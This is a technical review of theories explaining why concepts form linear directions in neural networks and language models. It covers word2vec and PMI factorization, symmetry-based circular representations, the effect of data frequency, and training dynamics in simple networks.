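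The result changes if the network has to report shape and colour as two separate labels. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a network with one hidden layer, a squared-error loss and weight decay has an abstraction score of exactly 1 at every global minimum. In the coloured-shapes example, one optimal hidden layer has four neurons, one each for squares, circles, red objects and blue objects. The step from circle to square is then the same for both colours.

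| Training labels | Optimal layout | Shape readable? | XOR readable? | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate classes | tetrahedron | yes | yes | 0 |
| Shape and colour | square | yes | no | 1 |

The guarantee requires that all combinations of labels be equally common and that the inputs be either uncorrelated with one another or already organized along the labels. It fails if the inputs vary more strongly in ways unrelated to the labels. But the labels don't always have to be the concepts themselves. In simulations, *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* used yes-or-no tasks that each depended on a random mixture of the underlying variables, and the layer before the output still represented those variables abstractly.

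Next-word prediction resembles both rows of the table. Formally, each token is its own class, which favours the tetrahedron, and complete collapse would leave "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" with no common direction for sex. But Súkeník and colleagues assume that identical inputs always have the same label, whereas the same text can have many continuations. When the context settles the language but not the sex, the model has to give both "roi" and "reine" high scores. This pushes it toward a common direction for each shared concept, much as in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. The classifier results therefore support the idea that training on many overlapping distinctions produces parallel directions, but they don't establish it for language models.

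Trained networks often stop short of the optimum. Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on pictures of simple coloured objects and found that its abstraction score rose unevenly and levelled off well below 1. A theory of the optimum doesn't explain this pattern or how directions form before training converges.

### From the last layer to the middle

The most serious problem is that these arguments mostly concern the last layer, while most probing and steering uses middle layers. The loss doesn't determine how a middle layer represents anything. In principle, one could scramble its activations with an invertible non-linear function and have the next block unscramble them. The predictions would be identical, but concepts that had been linear in that layer might no longer be. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

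Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well a linear map could match each layer in one model to the corresponding layer in another. The last layers matched much better than three earlier ones. This agrees with the theory and suggests that prediction constrains the earlier layers less.

One reply appeals to the residual stream. If we ignore the normalization steps, the last activation is the middle activation $x_\ell$ plus the outputs $r_k$ of the later blocks. For two words with unembedding difference $\delta$,

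$$\log\frac{P(y_1\mid x)}{P(y_0\mid x)}=\delta\cdot x_\ell+\sum_{k\ge\ell}\delta\cdot r_k.$$

The first term is a linear read-out of the middle layer. If the later blocks add little along $\delta$, the concept must already be linear in the middle layer, in the same direction. But the later blocks may well add most of the component along $\delta$, and then the middle layer could represent the concept in any form.

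Another reply is that later blocks also start with linear maps. In Súkeník and colleagues' equations, a feedforward block computes $x+W_2\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, so each of its neurons receives a weighted sum of the stream. A single neuron can respond to a concept that is linear in the stream, but decoding an XOR-type code takes several. The log-odds argument also applies to attention, which copies information between positions in the text. A softmax sets how much is copied from each position, so for fixed earlier activations, the log-ratio of the weights on two positions is linear in the activation of the receiving position.

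These equations make linear codes convenient for later blocks, but not necessary. The opening section's network needed only two ReLU neurons and a sum to decode an XOR, and a large model has many thousands of neurons per block. A block also has nothing like the output vocabulary to specify which concepts its neurons should respond to.

Some support is more direct, but most of it comes from simpler networks. Wang, Johnston and Fusi extend their proof to deep feedforward networks, and the multi-task simulations also produced abstract representations in earlier layers. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes, as a hypothesis, that training aligns each layer's representations with its weights and gradients, whatever the task. Such alignment wouldn't by itself make human concepts linear.

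Another difficulty for the prediction view is that the clearest directions in language models tend to be in the middle layers, even though the pressure to make concepts linear should be strongest at the end. A plausible explanation is that the last activation is used only to predict the next word, while middle-layer activations are also used at later positions through attention. A model might keep track of who is speaking for hundreds of words, even when this doesn't affect the next word. This would explain why the middle layers represent more concepts, but not why they represent them linearly.

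## The view that the statistics of text make concepts linear

If all good models of the same text share its linear structure, as the identifiability theorems suggest, that structure may come from the text itself. Several groups argue that it already exists in counts of how often words appear near each other. The case is strong for word vectors, because theorists can calculate them from these counts, but weaker for language models, whose activations depend on the whole context.

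### Word vectors as compressed counts

Let $P(i)$ be the share of word $i$ in a text, and $P(i,j)$ the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\ln\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

It is zero if the words appear near each other as often as expected by chance, and $\ln 4\approx1.39$ if they appear together four times as often.

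Training word2vec means teaching it to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. Each word has one vector $w_i$ for itself and another, $w'_i$, for its role as a neighbour. If there are $k$ random pairs for every real one, the loss for words $i$ and $j$ depends on $z=w_i\cdot w'_j$ as

$$P(i,j)\ln(1+e^{-z})+k\,P(i)P(j)\ln(1+e^{z}).$$

The first term favours a large $z$ and the second a small one. They balance when $e^z=P(i,j)/(k\,P(i)P(j))$, and so

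$$w_i\cdot w'_j=\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)-\ln k.$$

Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that word2vec implicitly factorizes the matrix of pointwise mutual information between words, shifted by a constant. It compresses this table, which has an entry for every pair of words, into a short list of numbers, or vector, for each word. The factorization can be exact only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the rank of the table. In practice they have far fewer, so it is approximate.

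### When "queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man"

Suppose we take 1,000 uses of each of four words and count how often certain other words appear nearby. The numbers are invented.

| Neighbour | man | woman | king | queen | ln(woman/man) | ln(queen/king) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| she | 20 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
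| princess | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| hive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 3.00 |

The last two columns are differences in PMI, because the overall frequency of the neighbour cancels. They agree in the first four rows. If they agreed for every neighbour, and the neighbours' vectors spanned the space, the two corresponding differences between word vectors would be equal. This is essentially Marconato and colleagues' argument for parallel unembeddings, with single neighbours in place of whole contexts.

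The beekeeping word "hive" also reduces the agreement here. With it included, the cosine similarity between the last two columns is only 0.63. But a real vocabulary contains many more words that mark sex. With 100 of them, each as informative as "she", the similarity would be 0.98 even with "hive" included.

The logarithm also matters because it turns equal ratios into equal differences. "Princess" is four times as common near the female word in both pairs, but the raw difference is 3 for the commoners and 30 for the royals.

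Two earlier papers make the link between PMI and analogies precise. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the linear relationship from PMI factorization, with explicit error terms. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives an exact condition, which depends partly on how often the words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", appear together. But in 2020, Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair and found that analogies survived. The cause of the parallel differences in practice must therefore be spread over many other words.

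### Learning the counts one subspace at a time

Since word2vec can't reproduce the PMI matrix exactly, we need to know which approximation it learns. The obvious guess is the one with the smallest squared error, but this turns out to be badly wrong. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared several methods on two billion words of Wikipedia, with 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words:

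| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on an approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Best fit to the matrix $M^\star$ below | 66.3% |
| Best fit to PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Best fit to PMI | 8.4% |

PMI falls towards minus infinity for words that almost never appear together, so a least-squares fit wastes much of its capacity on such pairs.

Karkada and colleagues approximated the loss instead of its solution. If we expand the two logarithms around $z=0$ and drop everything beyond $z^2$, the loss for a pair is smallest at

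$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\big)}.$$

For words that appear together four times as often as expected by chance, this quantity is 1.2, close to the PMI of 1.39. For words that never appear together, it is −2, while the PMI is minus infinity.

They also gave each word a single vector for both roles and weighted all pairs equally. The total loss then measures the squared distance between $M^\star$ and the table of inner products $w_i\cdot w_j$. Gradient descent from small random vectors learns the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue, much as a deep linear network learns its modes. An eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ emerges after a time of about $\tfrac1\lambda\ln(\lambda/s_0^2)$, where $s_0^2$ is its initial size, and learning stops once all the dimensions of the word vectors are in use. The calculation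 requires no assumptions about the text, but the step that allows a random starting point has been derived without a full proof so far.

The analysis requires small initial weights and very small steps on the full data. Karkada and colleagues treat these requirements as conveniences and regard the expanded loss and the equal weighting as the real approximations. The scores above suggest that neither approximation does much harm, and the learned features also closely resemble those of word2vec. The first three principal components correspond to biography, government and geography, but the hundredth has no obvious meaning.

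Differences that reflect a concept such as tense, like "went" minus "going", combine a handful of the leading components with noise from many others, rather than matching a single component. As the vectors gain dimensions, the part that such word pairs share first strengthens relative to the noise, then weakens. So even in word vectors, a concept direction is something of a by-product of a few strong patterns in the text that happen to line up with the concept.

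### Attributes that act independently

This theory describes which patterns word2vec learns, but not why sex and royalty should add. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a reason. They describe each word by $d$ yes-or-no attributes, written $\alpha_i^k=\pm1$, and assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. If both values of each attribute are equally common,

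$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^d\big(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the strength of attribute $k$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\text{constant}+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k,\qquad \gamma_k=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

Vectors with the coordinates $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_i^k$ reproduce this exactly, apart from the constant. If $s_k=0.6$ for sex, words of the same sex appear together 1.6 times as often as chance and words of opposite sex 0.4 times as often, which gives the ratio of four in the table above. Each word's coordinate for sex is then ±0.83, whatever its other attributes, so changing sex moves every word by the same vector and the abstraction score is 1.

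Without the logarithm, the expanded product contains extra terms such as $s_1s_2\,\alpha^1\alpha^2$, which correspond to XOR-type combinations of attributes. Vectors that encode these terms no longer have parallel differences. In tests on 19,544 analogies with counts from Wikipedia, the logarithm did better than the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

The model assumes that every combination of attributes is a word. This is false, but it matters little. Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. This is because the eigenvalues that carry attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, while those of random noise grow only with the square root of that number.

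The same reasoning explains Chiang and colleagues' result. Deleting the co-occurrences of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on changes one entry in each row of the table, but thousands of other entries still reflect sex. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted these co-occurrences from the Wikipedia counts, accuracy barely fell.

They also criticize an influential account by Arora and colleagues (2016), who model text as a random walk through a space of meanings and conclude that inner products of word vectors equal PMI. That argument assumes that the vectors point evenly in all directions. If they did, the PMI matrix would have $d$ equal eigenvalues, but the measured eigenvalues vary widely.

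Korchinski and colleagues assume that attributes are independent, with each multiplying the counts by its own factor. Additive vectors follow almost immediately from this assumption, so the theory mostly replaces the question of why concepts are linear with the question of why attributes are independent. "Queen" violates the assumption because it has a second meaning, and they list words with several meanings as a limitation. GloVe's score of under 30% on the larger analogy test suggests that many relations don't satisfy the assumption either.

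### Circles for months, curves for years

Some concepts have more than two values. Take the four seasons, and suppose that each has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors

- winter (1, 0)
- spring (0, 1)
- summer (−1, 0)
- autumn (0, −1)

have exactly these inner products, and they lie on a circle. Nothing in the text says that seasons are circular. The circle follows from the fact that each pair's count depends only on how far apart the two seasons are.

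*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of equally spaced words whose co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them, a property the paper calls translation symmetry. If the words form a ring, the eigenvectors of the table are always sine and cosine waves. If $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the coordinates of a month come in pairs, $a_n\cos(\pi nx)$ and $a_n\sin(\pi nx)$, and plotting the first pair for every month gives the circle.

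The sizes $a_n$ depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. If it falls exponentially, with a decay length $\sigma$, then up to a common factor and for many closely spaced words

$$a_n^2=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

With a decay length of half a year ($\sigma=1$), the second wave is about half as large as the first, and the third is about a third as large as the first. A plot of the two main components therefore shows a circle, and adding a third component shows that the circle is bent.

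Years don't wrap around, so their representations form an open curve, made of waves whose frequencies aren't whole numbers. A linear read-out can still recover a quantity such as the year from a curved representation, because a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced words with wrap-around, the squared error of the best read-out from $r$ principal components falls at least as fast as roughly $1/r$. For positions on a map, the rate is $1/\sqrt r$. They also trained probes on 60 years between 1900 and 2020, and the training error fell at about the predicted rate.

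The symmetry holds well for months and years in Wikipedia, except that "May" deviates because it is also a verb, and the two world wars put kinks in the curve of years. The proof assumes that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, but in practice about half of them are negative. The theory still predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves in that case, but not their absolute size.

To test the theory on a language model, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The activations for months formed a circle and those for years an open curve. For 48 US states, the main components varied slowly across the map, both in Gemma and in a related model that produces vectors for whole texts. They had to leave out Gemma's first component because it picked out states whose names take two tokens. They mostly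 compared shapes, and the counts came from Wikipedia, not from Gemma's training text. The results are good evidence for the shape of the representation but don't establish that the counts caused it.

An experiment on word vectors tests the cause more directly. Researchers set the co-occurrences between months to chance level and recomputed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" still tended to appear near certain months. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

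Translation symmetry follows from a simple model in which the time of year raises or lowers the probability of many words, so it no longer has to be assumed. The corresponding experiment on a language model would require pretraining it on edited text. If the theory carries over, removing only the sentences that mention two months should have little effect on the circle, while removing seasonal patterns throughout the text should destroy it.

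### How often a fact has to appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked directly for an effect of word counts in language models. They studied factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they took the activation $s$ for the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer and the final activation $o$ from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They approximated the model's computation from $s$ to $o$ by one linear map, $o\approx Ws+b$, where $W$ is the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$, averaged over eight examples and rescaled. Their main measure, causality, is the share of cases in which using this map to edit $s$ changes the model's answer to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar".

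They used OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, all of which have public training text. For the OLMo models, they counted more than 10,000 names and terms in about 2 trillion tokens and tested eight checkpoints. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, at 0.66 with the subjects' frequency alone and at 0.59 with the objects'. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter how early in training a relation reached the threshold.

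These thresholds are averages over whole relations, and nobody changed the text to see whether the maps changed. Frequent facts are also easier to learn, and the correlation between co-occurrence and accuracy in OLMo-7B was 0.74. The relation between stars and constellations is the most informative exception. Its pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B answered 84% of the questions correctly, but causality was 44%. The model evidently stored many of these facts in a form that one linear map could not capture.

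Random error in the counts used to calculate PMI may partly explain the effect of frequency. A count of 21 has a random error of about 22%, compared with about 3% for a count of 1,000, so the regularities that produce linear structure are clearer for frequent pairs. But this can't fully explain the effect, since OLMo-1B needed about four times as many examples as OLMo-7B from a similar body of text.

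If linearity reflects frequency, it should be possible to use a model's activations to estimate how often a word occurred in its training text. Merullo and colleagues fitted such a predictor on one of two models, OLMo-7B or GPT-J, and applied it to the other. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Predictor | Objects, GPT-J | Objects, OLMo | Pairs, GPT-J | Pairs, OLMo |
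|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of linearity | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| The model's probabilities for the answer | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The method works fairly well for objects in GPT-J, but for pairs in OLMo it is no better in practice than guessing the average. This is awkward because pair counts had correlated most strongly with linearity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the pair counts may be too tightly clustered for a predictor to beat the average. Individual errors can also be huge, as with the constellation Boötes, for which the estimate was 346 times too high.

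### From words to contexts

In word2vec, each word has one vector, and co-occurrence counts determine it almost completely. A language model instead produces a new activation for each context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the argument to models that predict the next token, and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. This extension is difficult because most long contexts occur only once. One can count how often "king" appears near "throne", but a table of counts for whole contexts is nearly empty, so a network's prediction in a new context depends on which old contexts it treats as similar.

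In Gemma 2 2B, the activation for the bare word "May" lies off the circle of months in every layer. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the activation moves towards the circle over successive layers. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence can account for the circle but not for this movement.

Such movements are far from uniform. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into different prompts, such as ones about a word's sensory properties or a typical situation. The main direction of the resulting changes accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec tended to move less, but the correlations were only about −0.2 to −0.3. They also found that the 23 models they studied arrange concepts in similar ways, and report that co-occurrence statistics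 can't fully explain this similarity.

Some directions don't correspond to anything in a table of words. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", and measured how the activation changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The average change is a direction for "the second fact instead of the first". When Zhou added such vectors to the activations for new lists of four facts, with new names and foods, a Qwen model gave the intended answer 84% of the time. The rates for Gemma and Llama models were 54% and 36%. Random vectors almost never worked, and directions computed from the questions without the facts didn't work either. The models presumably learned these directions from regularities in text, but not from associations between particular words.

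Both groups of theorists mention hierarchies as another gap. Neither independent attributes nor translation symmetry describes a tree of categories. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used linear maps to find directions for parent categories, such as Japan for Tokyo, in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. These directions identified the right parent in 75% of cases and could change the model's answer in 56%.

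### Concepts that no single word marks

Truthfulness is harder still, because it's a property of combinations. Of the four sentences that say Paris or Rome is the capital of France or Italy, two are true and two are false:

- France–Paris: true
- Italy–Rome: true
- France–Rome: false
- Italy–Paris: false.

If a representation only adds up word vectors, the vectors for "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" have the same total as those for "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". No linear read-out can then separate the true sentences from the false ones, which is the XOR problem. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) can help, because "France" appears with "Paris" more often than with "Rome", but that information is in the inner product of the two word vectors, which a linear read-out of their sum cannot compute. A network therefore has to compute whether the city and country match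 before its representation can have a direction for truth.

The seasonal words suggest how the statistical view might extend to truth. The accuracy of a passage is a hidden variable, like the time of year, and it affects many words. For example, a false claim makes a correction more likely. A network that estimates this variable can use it in many predictions, which might favour a shared direction. But that direction could partly reflect the kind of text in which false claims occur. None of these theories derives a direction for truth. A theory that did would have to explain how the network computes the variable, which depends on its architecture and training as well as the text.

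## The view that linear structure depends on how training unfolds

Architecture and training matter even for concepts much simpler than truth. Two networks can learn the same labels equally well, but the direction from circle to square may be the same for red and blue objects in only one of them. Yang and colleagues calculate how such differences arise by tracking the two shape directions, one for each color, from the random initial weights to the end of training. They use networks simple enough to solve exactly, and find that alignment depends on the data, the depth, the size of the initial weights and the function $\phi$. In their model, near-perfect alignment is often temporary.

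### Signal and interaction

Let $s$ be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let $c$ be +1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. One can always write the average activations of the four classes as

$$\mu(s,c)=\mu_0+s\,\mu_S+c\,\mu_C+sc\,\mu_{SC}.$$

The vector $\mu_S$ is the effect of shape alone, and $\mu_C$ is the effect of colour alone. The product $sc$ is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two classes, so $\mu_{SC}$ is the effect of the XOR of shape and colour. Changing a circle to a square moves the activation by $2(\mu_S+\mu_{SC})$ if the object is red and by $2(\mu_S-\mu_{SC})$ if it is blue. The shape direction therefore changes with colour only if $\mu_{SC}$ is nonzero.

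If $\mu_S$ and $\mu_{SC}$ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the two steps, which is the abstraction score, is

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\lVert\mu_{SC}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu_S\rVert^2}.$$

Yang and colleagues call the shape part the signal and the XOR part the interaction or "noise", though a network may well need it. $\nu$ is therefore a noise ratio. In the opening section's layer with three coordinates, $\mu_S$ is (1, 1, 0) and $\mu_{SC}$ is (0, 0, −1), so the noise ratio is 1/2 and the score is 1/3, as before. A ratio of 1 gives the tetrahedron, with a score of 0. Above 1, the score is negative, and the shape step among red objects points partly against the shape step among blue objects. A score of exactly 1 is equivalent to Park and colleagues' yes-or-no condition for a concept to have an input-side direction, so the score is a graded version of that condition.

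The score also determines how well a probe transfers, through the formula in the opening section. If the blue squares and circles are four standard deviations apart, a shape probe fitted on red objects misclassifies about 2% of blue ones at a score of 1, about 20% at 0.43 and 50% at 0. With a negative score, the probe does worse than guessing. These figures assume the threshold sits midway between the two blue classes. If colour also moves the activation along the probe's direction, a probe that keeps its old threshold can make more errors than this.

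### Where training ends

The basic model is a linear network with one hidden layer. It trains on a squared-error loss with a penalty on the read-out weights, and Yang and colleagues assume that the read-out is always optimal for the current hidden layer. They also assume that swapping red with blue, or squares with circles, throughout the data leaves all similarities between examples unchanged. Under this two-factor symmetry, shape, colour and interaction are separate modes that never mix.

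Let $x_m$ and $y_m$ be the strengths of mode $m$ in the inputs and in the targets, and $a_m$ its strength in the hidden layer. If we choose the units so that the best read-out reproduces a fraction $a_m/(1+a_m)$ of the mode in the targets, then

$$\frac{da_m}{dt}=k\,x_my_m\,\frac{a_m}{(1+a_m)^2},$$

where $k$ is the same for all modes. While $a_m$ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate $kx_my_m$. Once it is large, the right-hand side is roughly $kx_my_m/a_m$, and the mode grows only like $\sqrt{2kx_my_mt}$. The noise ratio in the hidden layer therefore approaches the square root of the product of the input ratio $\nu_x$ and the target ratio $\nu_y$, and the final score is

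$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

For example, an input ratio of 0.5 and a target ratio of 0.32 give a hidden ratio of 0.4 and a score of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. The initial weights don't affect this value. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final score is 1. Labels that encode shape and colour separately have a target ratio of 0, and four unrelated class labels have a target ratio of 1.

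To see why the ratio ends up at 0.4, suppose that the hidden layer and the read-out contribute equally to turning inputs into targets. Each then has to multiply the noise ratio by the same factor, 0.8, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.4 in the hidden layer and from 0.4 to 0.32 in the read-out.

The same reasoning works for deeper networks. Yang and colleagues prove that if all the hidden layers amplify each mode equally, the noise ratio goes from its value at the inputs to its value at the targets in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. With three hidden layers there are four steps, and each multiplies the ratio by about 0.894.

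| | Noise ratio | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hidden layer 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Targets | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Going from one hidden layer to three thus raises the last layer's score from 0.43 to 0.47 and lowers the transfer error in the example above from about 20% to about 17%. Adding more layers can't raise the score above that of the targets, which is 0.52. If the targets are noisier than the inputs, extra depth lowers the score.

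This model can't explain the steady improvement with depth that Alain and Bengio found. Their probes measured how well information could be read out linearly from each layer, and depth can't improve that in a linear network, because any linear read-out of a hidden layer is also a linear read-out of the input. In the model, depth changes only how consistent the directions are.

### Why small initial weights bring the score close to 1

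The final score is often well below the highest score reached during training. In the example, the product of the two noise ratios is 0.16, so the interaction at first grows at 0.16 times the rate of the signal. A wide layer with random weights starts with roughly the same noise ratio as its inputs, here 0.5. By the time the signal has grown a thousandfold, the interaction has only tripled, so the layer's noise ratio has fallen to about 0.0015 and the score has risen from 0.33 to 0.997.

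Growth slows down once a mode's strength approaches 1. The signal gets there first and then creeps upwards, while the interaction is still growing exponentially. The interaction gradually catches up, and the score falls back to 0.43. The smaller the initial weights, the longer the exponential phase lasts and the greater the signal's lead. For this example, the exact solution gives these peaks:

| Initial strength of the signal | Highest score during training |
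|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99999 |

The first row shows lazy training, in which the score barely rises above its final value. The last row shows rich training. Yang and colleagues prove that the score's peak approaches 1 as the initial weights shrink, if the product of the noise ratios is below 1 and the score starts below its final value.

They also prove that the time the score spends near 1 grows in proportion to the logarithm of the inverse of the signal's initial strength. The times given here are in units of how long the signal takes to first grow by a factor of 2.7. If the initial strength is one millionth, the score passes 0.99 at time 5.5 and stays above it until about time 72. If the initial strength is one trillionth, the score stays above 0.99 until about time 160. Anyone who stopped training during this period would see an almost perfectly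 linear concept, with no sign that the linearity was temporary.

In this model, near-perfect alignment means that learning is incomplete. When the alignment score drops below 0.99 in the run that starts at one in a million, the read-out reproduces about 90% of the shape part of the targets but only 4% of the interaction. If the targets contain an interaction, the network can fit it only if the hidden layer also contains some interaction, which makes the shape directions diverge. Language models usually stop training while the loss is still falling, so some of their concepts might be in a similar state. This is speculative because nobody has measured the relevant noise ratios for real text.

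### Mixed neurons and ReLU

Nonlinear networks also apply $\phi$ to each neuron's weighted sum. Yang and colleagues studied two choices of $\phi$: erf, which is S-shaped, and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fraction $\omega$ between 0 and 1. (With $\omega=0$, this is the ordinary ReLU.) They proved that, in very wide layers, applying either function to the weighted sums never raises a positive score and generally lowers it. This attenuation law holds throughout training.

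The two-neuron layer from the opening section, with values $h_1=s+c$ and $h_2=s-c$, has a score of 1. If four ReLU neurons receive $h_1$, $h_2$, $-h_1$ and $-h_2$, the score falls to 0 because each neuron responds to only one class: the first to red squares, the second to blue squares, the third to blue circles and the fourth to red circles. But if the four neurons receive $s$, $-s$, $c$ and $-c$ instead, each depends on a single concept and the score stays at 1.

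The loss of alignment therefore comes from neurons that mix the two concepts. Yang and colleagues assume that the weighted sums are normally distributed across neurons, so their layer contains every possible mixture. If shape and colour are equally strong, with no interaction and no variation within classes, alignment drops from 1 to $1/(\pi-1)$, or about 0.47, under their formula for ReLU.

This assumption also explains an apparent conflict with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, which predicts a score of exactly 1 after a ReLU at every global minimum. The optimal layer from the section on prediction has one neuron for each shape and each colour, as in the second version of the example. The two results therefore concern layers with different kinds of neurons, and which result applies depends on the kind that training produces.

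In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) had already found that the answer depends on $\phi$. They trained networks with one hidden layer on four random clusters of inputs, two labelled 0 and two labelled 1. In networks with tanh, another S-shaped function, the hidden layer came to reflect the labels, and the parallelism score (the neuroscientists' name for the abstraction score) was high. ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. The trained labels were easy to read in both kinds of network, but groupings of the clusters that the networks weren't trained on became easier to read in ReLU networks during training and harder to read in tanh networks.

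Alleman and colleagues trace the difference to the slope of $\phi$, which multiplies every update to a neuron's weights. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for inputs that switch the neuron on and 0 for the rest. Each neuron therefore learns only from inputs to which it already responds, and training strengthens its random initial selectivity. The slope of tanh is largest for inputs to which the neuron barely responds. Those inputs cause the biggest updates, which evens out the differences within a class, and nearly all neurons end up tuned to the difference between classes.

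This pattern is fairly robust but has limits. When the two classes formed an XOR arrangement in the input, neither kind of network developed a consistent direction for the label, because a single hidden layer can't produce one. With more noise in the training inputs, tanh networks switched abruptly to ReLU-like representations.

Yang and colleagues' theory agrees with these experiments. For erf with a small input scale and a weak read-out penalty, the final score of the weighted sums is close to the value for a linear network. For ReLU it depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. The contrast is greatest for pure labels, which always lead to a final score of 1 in a linear network. In a ReLU network, the final score of the weighted sums is:

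- 1 if the input noise ratio is at most 1
- 0 if the ratio is about 3.5
- −0.33 if the ratio is about 6.5.

As the ratio grows further, the score approaches −1, so the shape direction among red objects approaches the opposite of the one among blue objects. With a leaky ReLU, the score stays at 1 for noisier inputs, up to an input ratio of 9 when $\omega=0.5$.

However, ReLU can do better than the linear network. With an input ratio of 0.6, a target ratio of 0.1 and $\omega=0.5$, its predicted final score is 0.65, compared with 0.61 for a linear network. Yang and colleagues conjecture, but don't test experimentally, that this reliance on the inputs helps ReLU-like functions succeed at next-word prediction, where nobody can design clean targets.

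### When theories predict perfect alignment

The main theories of perfect alignment assume conditions under which the score should be 1. Wang and colleagues' theorem is about pure labels, and the inputs it allows have noise ratios between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues' result for ReLU and pure labels gives a score of 1 before $\phi$ in exactly this range. If the interaction in the inputs is stronger, the conditions of Wang and colleagues' theorem no longer hold, and Yang and colleagues' theory predicts a score below 1.

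The convolutional network's score levelled off well below 1, which is consistent with the theorem about global minima because the network's labels had a noise ratio of 0.125. This result illustrates why a theory for impure targets is useful.

Jiang and colleagues' score of 1 is a limit for a different loss and different data, so it isn't directly comparable with the formula for the final score. For language models, the target noise ratio is probably not zero, because the next word is one sample from many possible continuations and its probability can depend on combinations of concepts as well as on each concept separately.

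### Tests on images and words

Yang and colleagues first tested the theory on small residual networks (ResNets), using images of red or blue cubes and spheres from the 3dshapes dataset. The size and orientation of the object and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. They trained the networks on labels with a built-in interaction, using 20 random starting points in each condition. Networks with larger initial weights had lower peak scores during training, and deeper networks had higher final scores, as the theory predicts. In networks with eight blocks, the score also rose from one layer to the next.

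These experiments used ReLU networks, ordinary training of all the weights, and images with many irrelevant variations, so they are a reasonable test of the main trends, but they don't test the numerical laws.

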